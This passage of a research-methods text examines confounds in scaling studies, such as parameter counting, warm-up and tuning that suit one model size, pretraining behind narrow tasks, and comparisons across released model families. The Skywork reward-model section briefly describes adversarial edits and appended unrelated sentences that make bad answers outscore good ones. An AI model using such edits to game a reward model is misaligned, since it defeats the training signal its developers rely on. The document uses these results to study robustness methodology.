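The best-documented confound of this kind comes from research on prediction loss, not robustness. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) both asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between model size and training text. The second study is usually called Chinchilla, after the model its researchers trained. Both describe the best model size *N*\* for a compute budget *C* by a power law:

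*N*\* = constant × *C*^*a*

Kaplan and colleagues first estimated *a* as 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 after a correction for batch size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated about 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the optimal model would be about 29 times larger if *a* is 0.73, but only about 10 times larger if it is 0.5.

| Exponent *a* | Model size grows | Training text grows |
|---|---|---|
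| 0.88 | 58-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.73 | 29-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 0.50 | 10-fold | 10-fold |

Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on, according to Chinchilla's law.

The two teams held different things fixed. Kaplan and colleagues trained every model with the same batch size, about 524,000 tokens, and the same learning-rate schedule. The learning rate rose to its peak over 3,000 warm-up steps, then decayed slowly on a schedule planned for 131 billion tokens. Their parameter count left out embeddings. Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters and planned a separate decay for each amount of training text. They suggested that the difference in decay schedules explained the disagreement.

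In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that suggestion with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan's method using 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text. Then they corrected one feature after another and estimated the exponent after each change.

| Method | *a* on OpenWebText2 | *a* on RefinedWeb |
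|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also planning a decay for each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's internal numbers into predictions of the next token. Leaving it out of the compute count understates the total by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, so the error changes with model size.

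The warm-up was also too long for small models. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens, but a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million training tokens by Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, so it would finish training with its learning rate at 6% of the intended peak. Small models therefore needed extra text to complete the warm-up, which inflated the estimated optimal amount of text at low compute and made that amount appear to grow too slowly as compute increased. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warm-up with one whose length in tokens equals the number of parameters.

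The batch size caused a similar problem, since 100 million tokens in batches of 524,000 make only about 190 steps. Porian and colleagues searched for the best batch size and learning rate at several small model sizes and extrapolated to the rest. The smaller batches gave poor results until the researchers also raised β₂, which controls how long the optimiser averages past squared gradients. A researcher who tunes the obvious settings can therefore still put some model sizes at a disadvantage by leaving another setting unchanged.

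Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the planned decay, but it hardly changed the exponent. It did lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so a setting can greatly affect quality without explaining a particular disagreement. By contrast, shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets, which means giving the correct next token about 1.6 times the probability, but neither helped much at the largest. A study that used the original settings would therefore have exaggerated how much a small model's size hurts its performance.

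As in any one-at-a-time design, the effect attributed to each correction may depend on the order in which the corrections are made. Porian and colleagues also ran one combination outside the sequence, using the tuned optimiser with Kaplan's count and warm-up, which completes a small grid for RefinedWeb.

| Optimiser settings | Kaplan's count and warm-up | Corrected count and warm-up |
|---|---|---|
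| Same for every size | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Tuned for each size | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Correcting the count and warm-up lowers the exponent by 0.24 in one row and 0.22 in the other. This difference is within the uncertainty of the estimates, so there is no sign of an interaction, and the order of these two groups of corrections mattered little. Because the count and warm-up change together in the grid, it cannot be used to separate their effects.

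### One main cause or three

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap to the parameter count alone, combined with Kaplan's use of small models. From the designs in the Chinchilla study, they estimated that a model with *n* parameters outside the embeddings has this many in total:

total = *n* + 47,491 × *n*^(1/3)

A model with *n* = 1 million has 5.7 million parameters in total, and one with *n* = 100 million has 122 million. The second model is 100 times as large as the first by Kaplan's count, which excludes embeddings, but only 21 times as large by total parameters. At 10 billion, the embeddings add about 1% and the two counts nearly agree.

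To see how much this could explain, Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. When they counted parameters and compute as Kaplan had, the simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with the full count and 0.74 without the embeddings. With the full count, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.58 when they changed how they set the learning rate.

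Pearce and Song make almost the same correction to the count as Porian and colleagues, since both add one table with a row for every token in the vocabulary. The two teams also agree that Hoffmann and colleagues were wrong to suspect learning-rate decay as the cause of the discrepancy. They disagree about how much the warm-up explains. Pearce and Song start from Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73 and reach 0.5 by correcting only the count. When Porian and colleagues apply their corrections in sequence on RefinedWeb, correcting the count lowers the exponent by 0.13 and correcting the warm-up lowers it by another 0.10.

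Part of the disagreement may come from the range of model sizes. Embeddings make up most of a very small model, and Pearce and Song's trained models are much smaller than most of Porian and colleagues'. The simulation shows that the count could produce a figure like Kaplan's, but it includes no warm-up, so it cannot show that the real warm-up had no effect on the exponent. Another set of runs with a tuned optimiser, the full count and Kaplan's long warm-up would help decide. The exponent should be about 0.6 if the effects add up as they did in the sequence, or about 0.5 if the count explains nearly everything. Until then, Porian and colleagues' account has better support, because they trained models at roughly the compute Kaplan used, about a thousand times what Pearce and Song's experiments had.

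Chinchilla's parameter counts are also uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the sizes of all 50 models from their published dimensions. For every model, the standard formula gave a different size from the one reported, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Refitting the scaling law with the recalculated sizes changed little, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

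Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes to see which errors would have mattered. Multiplying every size by the same number shifted the best ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every size made the ratio rise or fall with compute. The smallest model had 42 million parameters, and adding or subtracting up to 40 million gave estimates from 0.20 to 0.48 for the exponent that describes how size affects loss. An error that changes small models by a larger percentage than large ones can therefore create or hide a trend, while a constant percentage error is mostly harmless.

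Robustness studies that plot an outcome against model size also have to choose which count to use, and the choice changed Canale's estimate of how fast the cost of defence grows. Refitting with the other count requires no new training, so there is little excuse for reporting only one.

### Rules that carry settings across sizes

Tuning each model size separately takes substantial compute, though less than one might expect. Porian and colleagues' search used about as much compute as one or two of their scaling experiments, and they later calculated that tuning only models of up to 57 million parameters would have sufficed, with 7% of the compute. Because their search trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, it may slightly favour that ratio, although their own checks suggest the effect is small.

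A common alternative is maximal update parameterisation, or μP. The researcher tunes a narrow "proxy" model, and μP specifies how to scale the learning rate and the spread of the initial weights as the network gets wider. The best base learning rate for the proxy is then approximately the best for the wide model. Plain μP covers only width, but later versions, such as CompleteP, also cover depth.

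Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, examined what else has to match before models of different sizes train in the same way. They divided each model's loss by its final loss and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Under μP, the curves for different sizes fell on top of one another when three things were equal:

- the shape of the learning-rate schedule
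- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the optimiser's timescale, τ

The timescale comes from weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so gradually erases old updates. The current weights are in effect a running average of recent updates, and τ is the length of that average as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = *B* / (η × λ × *D*)

where *B* is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and *D* the number of training tokens. Suppose a small model has a batch of 500,000 tokens, a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.1 and 20 billion training tokens. Then τ is 0.25. If a model ten times the size trains on ten times the text with the same other settings, τ falls to 0.025. The settings look identical, but the large model's weights now average over only 2.5% of its run. Cutting the weight decay to 0.01 would restore the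 match.

Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate η, weight decay λ and batch size *B* separately in models with 610 million parameters. Runs with the same timescale τ had loss curves of nearly the same shape, whichever setting had changed. At 20 tokens per parameter and similar τ, the curves roughly coincided for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. The curves did not coincide for Llama 2, a public model family whose tokens-per-parameter ratio and τ vary between sizes.

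Matching curves can also expose a faulty run. While training a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the researchers noticed its curve drifting away from those of the other sizes well before the raw loss looked wrong, and traced the drift to a numerical fault. In a study of model size, this check could catch a bad run before anyone mistook its results for an effect of size.

However, the cleanest way to isolate size is to train every model on the same text, as in Pythia, and this conflicts with the conditions for matching curves. Larger models then get fewer tokens per parameter. The best τ depends on that ratio, so each size needs its own τ, and the curves should no longer coincide.

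These rules also do not make the finished models equally capable. Dividing each model's loss curve by its final value hides the fact that the larger model ends with a lower loss, and matched loss curves do not measure resistance to attack. The rules cover only pretraining. If a study then fine-tunes the models or trains them against attacks, that stage has its own learning rate, which may again suit one size better.

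Differences in tuning can confound comparisons of model size. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin chose the strength of adversarial training by testing several values on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. For the 8-billion version, they reused those strengths and picked the learning rate by a simpler method. This was a sensible way to save compute, and both versions helped when used to train chatbots. But a comparison of the two sizes would also reflect the more careful tuning of the smaller model.

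### A narrow task on top of broad pretraining

Howe and colleagues' spam classifier answers one yes-or-no question, but it is not narrow in the sense the original claim requires, because it learned from general text first. If an email averages 500 tokens, three passes over 20,000 emails come to 30 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 300 billion in its pretraining. Whatever makes the classifier easy or hard to attack may come from that pretraining.

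This doesn't invalidate the comparison of model sizes, because every Pythia model had the same pretraining, but it does prevent any conclusion about breadth. Fine-tuning the same model on eight tasks instead of one would change only a small final part of its training, so a finding that breadth made no difference would mean little. The effects of size may also depend on the pretraining. A large model may resist attacks on film reviews because it learned more about language from general text, and a large network without that text might have no advantage.

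The obvious control is to train the same network from random weights on the narrow task alone. This needs relatively little compute. By the usual formula, training the largest Pythia classifier (11.6 billion parameters) this way would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about a seventh of the compute used to pretrain the smallest one. But 20,000 emails are far too few to learn English from, so the control would remove breadth and almost all of the data at once. It would show whether pretraining matters, but not whether the breadth of the text or its amount was responsible.

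Separating those requires a third version, pretrained on as many tokens of a single kind of text. That takes as much compute as the original pretraining, about 510 GPU hours for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Comparing broad, narrow and no pretraining at that size, with three seeds each, would take roughly 3,000 GPU hours. If the narrow version resisted attacks better than the broad one at similar accuracy, this would be evidence for the claim about narrow systems, at that size and on that task. Finding enough narrow text would be the harder part, since a language model gains little from training on a small collection dozens of times.

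Generated tasks avoid the shortage of text. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.42-million-parameter transformer from scratch to continue number sequences that follow simple hidden rules. A program assembled new training examples at every step from a library of 40,000 sequences. One run took about five days on a single GPU, so twelve runs would take about 1,440 GPU hours. They studied how the model recalls earlier sequences and did not test any attacks, but researchers studying robustness could use a similar task and know exactly what the model had learned from.

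Comparing a from-scratch model with a pretrained one also requires the same test for both. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured how many pairings, such as which person has which job, a model can keep track of in one input. A transformer with 4.98 million parameters, trained only on this task, had a capacity of 3.7 pairings, while the trend for pretrained models predicts 0.14 at that size. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against concluding that narrow training multiplies capacity by 26. They measured the two kinds of model by different criteria, and the trend cannot extend to such a small model because a capacity below one pairing has no meaning under their definition.

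Their small models also varied more between seeds than chance failures would explain, and some never learned the task within the allotted steps. A study that reported only the models that learned it would compare selected narrow models with unselected broad ones.

### Comparing released models

Many researchers train nothing and instead compare models that others have released. This gives them larger models and a wider range than they could afford to train, but the developers chose which combinations of factors exist. Larger models tend to be trained on more data, and often have better data and newer designs.

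Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images in six kinds of ways, including shifts in colour, overlaid geometric patterns and changes of artistic style, and averaged the attack success rates. When they fitted one factor at a time, ten times the data went with a success rate 3.16 points lower, and ten times the parameters with one 13.39 points lower. But data and model size had a correlation of 0.59. Fitting both together gave

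success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

Most of the apparent benefit of data disappeared. In an ordinary regression, the two estimates for data are related by

apparent effect of data = its own effect + effect of size × extra size that comes with the data

Here, 3.16 is about 0.46 + 12.53 × 0.22, so models with ten times the data were typically about 1.6 times as large (10^0.22). The data effect estimated in the single-factor fit therefore included the difference predicted by those extra parameters.

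The joint fit is an improvement, but its small coefficient for data does not measure the effect of adding data. The correlation of 0.59 between the two factors is a minor problem, since it makes each estimate only about 24% less precise than if the factors were unrelated. A bigger problem is that the formula omits other differences among the 36 models, including their design, training method, image resolution and data quality. DINOv2, the most robust family, was trained without labels on a curated collection. The largest SigLIP models were nearly as robust, but they used about 155 times as many images. The difference in efficiency could come from curation or from the training method, and comparing these models cannot separate the two.

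More direct comparisons within the same study suggest that data has a larger effect. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more images were almost always more robust. These comparisons hold model size fixed, but the image collections still differ in source and filtering.

The parameter counts are also distorted. The study lists a standard image transformer, ViT-B-16, at 88 million parameters and CLIP's version at 150 million. Most of the difference is CLIP's text network, which does not process the attacked image. The CLIP models also have much more data than most of the others, so counting the text network makes size and data harder to separate. Additive errors of this kind tilted the trends in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

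The outcome measure also adds some noise. For certain attacks, Zimmerli and colleagues had no matching unaltered images, so they estimated the success rate from two accuracies. Where they could check this estimate, it understated the true rate by an average of 3.1 points, about as much as the single-factor effect of using ten times as much data. This error would change the slopes if it varied with a model's accuracy, but not if it were constant.

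### Staying within one family

Comparing sizes within one family removes many of these differences. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) used this approach in *Saying, Not Knowing* to study quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They measured how many definitions of rare words a model loses at about 2.6 bits per weight. Across families, larger models lost fewer, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Because that comparison mixes size with family, they repeated it within six families that use the same tokeniser at every size, and the larger model lost fewer in five of them.

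That agreement supports an effect of size, but it rests on only six comparisons. If size made no difference, five or more of the six would still favour the larger model 11% of the time. Comparing models in pairs can also hide an uneven trend. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 7 billion parameters lost 4% of its definitions and the one with 1.5 billion lost 67%, but the smallest model, with 0.5 billion, did better than the one with 1.5 billion.

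Models in the same family may be trained differently. Bergsma and colleagues note that in public families the number of tokens per parameter often falls as size grows, and that developers usually make small models for everyday use by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Other developers prune a large model by removing parts of it, then train it further to repair the damage. Both methods pass on effects of the larger model's training data, so the small model's listed training set omits some of the data that shaped it. The small model may also inherit the larger one's weaknesses, which would make size look less important than it is. Even if a distilled model is as robust as the larger one, a small model trained alone may not be.

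Tamber and colleagues compared three Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. Robustness did not rise steadily with size. The 3-billion model generally needed the most edits before an attack could make a bad answer outscore a good one. In another attack, adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised its score more often as model size increased.

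These results refute the claim that a larger reward model is always more robust, but they are weak evidence that 3 billion parameters is a better size than 8 billion. There is only one model at each size, and if the order were random, the middle model would rank first a third of the time. The two smaller models also start from Llama 3.2, while the largest starts from Llama 3.1. The drop in robustness from 3 billion to 8 billion could therefore be due to the release, or to how its developers made the small models, as easily as to size. Starting all three reward models from Pythia checkpoints would remove that difference.

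### Estimating size and recipe together

With enough model families, a regression can estimate the effects of size and recipe at once. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with capacity, their measure of how many pairings a model can track. They classed models as "old" if their recipe dated from before 2023 and "modern" otherwise, then regressed capacity on recipe and size. The fit used 11 models from four families, all with at most 3 billion parameters.

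| Effect on log capacity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe | +0.12 | −0.52 to 0.36 |
| Log of model size | +0.82 | 0.70 to 1.21 |

Size has a clear effect within this group, but the result for recipe is close to uninformative. If the logarithms are natural, the interval for the recipe effect runs from 41% less capacity to 44% more. Only three of the models were modern. The 11 models also come from only four families, and models in the same family share a recipe, so they count as only four independent cases. For these reasons, Ravulapalli and Chadha call the null result weak.

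Their broader test covered 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters and used a cruder measure, the smallest number of pairings at which recall falls below a halfway mark. The median was 3 for models trained with old recipes and 16 for those trained with modern ones, which is a reason to think the recipe may matter. Size seemed to matter only in some model families.

| Family | Smallest number of pairings at the halfway mark, by model size |
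|---|---|
| Pythia | 3 (410 million), 4 (1.4 billion), 6 (2.8 billion), 4 (6.9 billion), 4 (12 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 (0.5 billion), 10 (1.5 billion), 24 (3 billion), 16 (7 billion) |

The two families are equal at small sizes and far apart at 3 billion parameters. This looks like an interaction, in which a modern recipe makes extra size more useful. The regression could not have found it because its formula has no interaction term and its three modern models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, below the sizes where the families differ most. Adding the term would not help without larger modern models to estimate it from.

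Even the broad test cannot show which part of a modern recipe matters, because the label covers more training text, better filtering and newer designs, which all arrived together. The pattern also has exceptions, since the old OPT-6.7B reached the top of the scale and the modern OLMoE scored only 6. The outcome measured is recall, so these results don't show how recipe or size affects robustness or gaming. For those outcomes, a regression on released models is best used to choose which combinations to train under one recipe.

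### Confounds and the runs that would test them

| Confound | How it shows | Run that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings suit one size | One learning rate, warm-up or batch size for every model; the smallest train for very few steps | Train the smallest and largest models with each other's settings and with their own |
| The parameter count is off by an amount that varies with size | The slope changes when embeddings or a text network are left out | None; refit the existing results with the other count |
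| Data grows with size | Equal tokens per parameter, or larger released models with larger training sets | Train one size on two amounts of data |
| Broad pretraining lies behind a narrow task | The "narrow" model starts from a general checkpoint | Pretrain the same network on as much text of one kind, then repeat the task |
| Recipe changes between families | The larger models are also newer, or the trend disappears within families | Train two sizes under each of two recipes |
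| Small models derive from larger ones | Documentation mentions a teacher model, distillation or pruning | Train the small size from random weights on the family's text |
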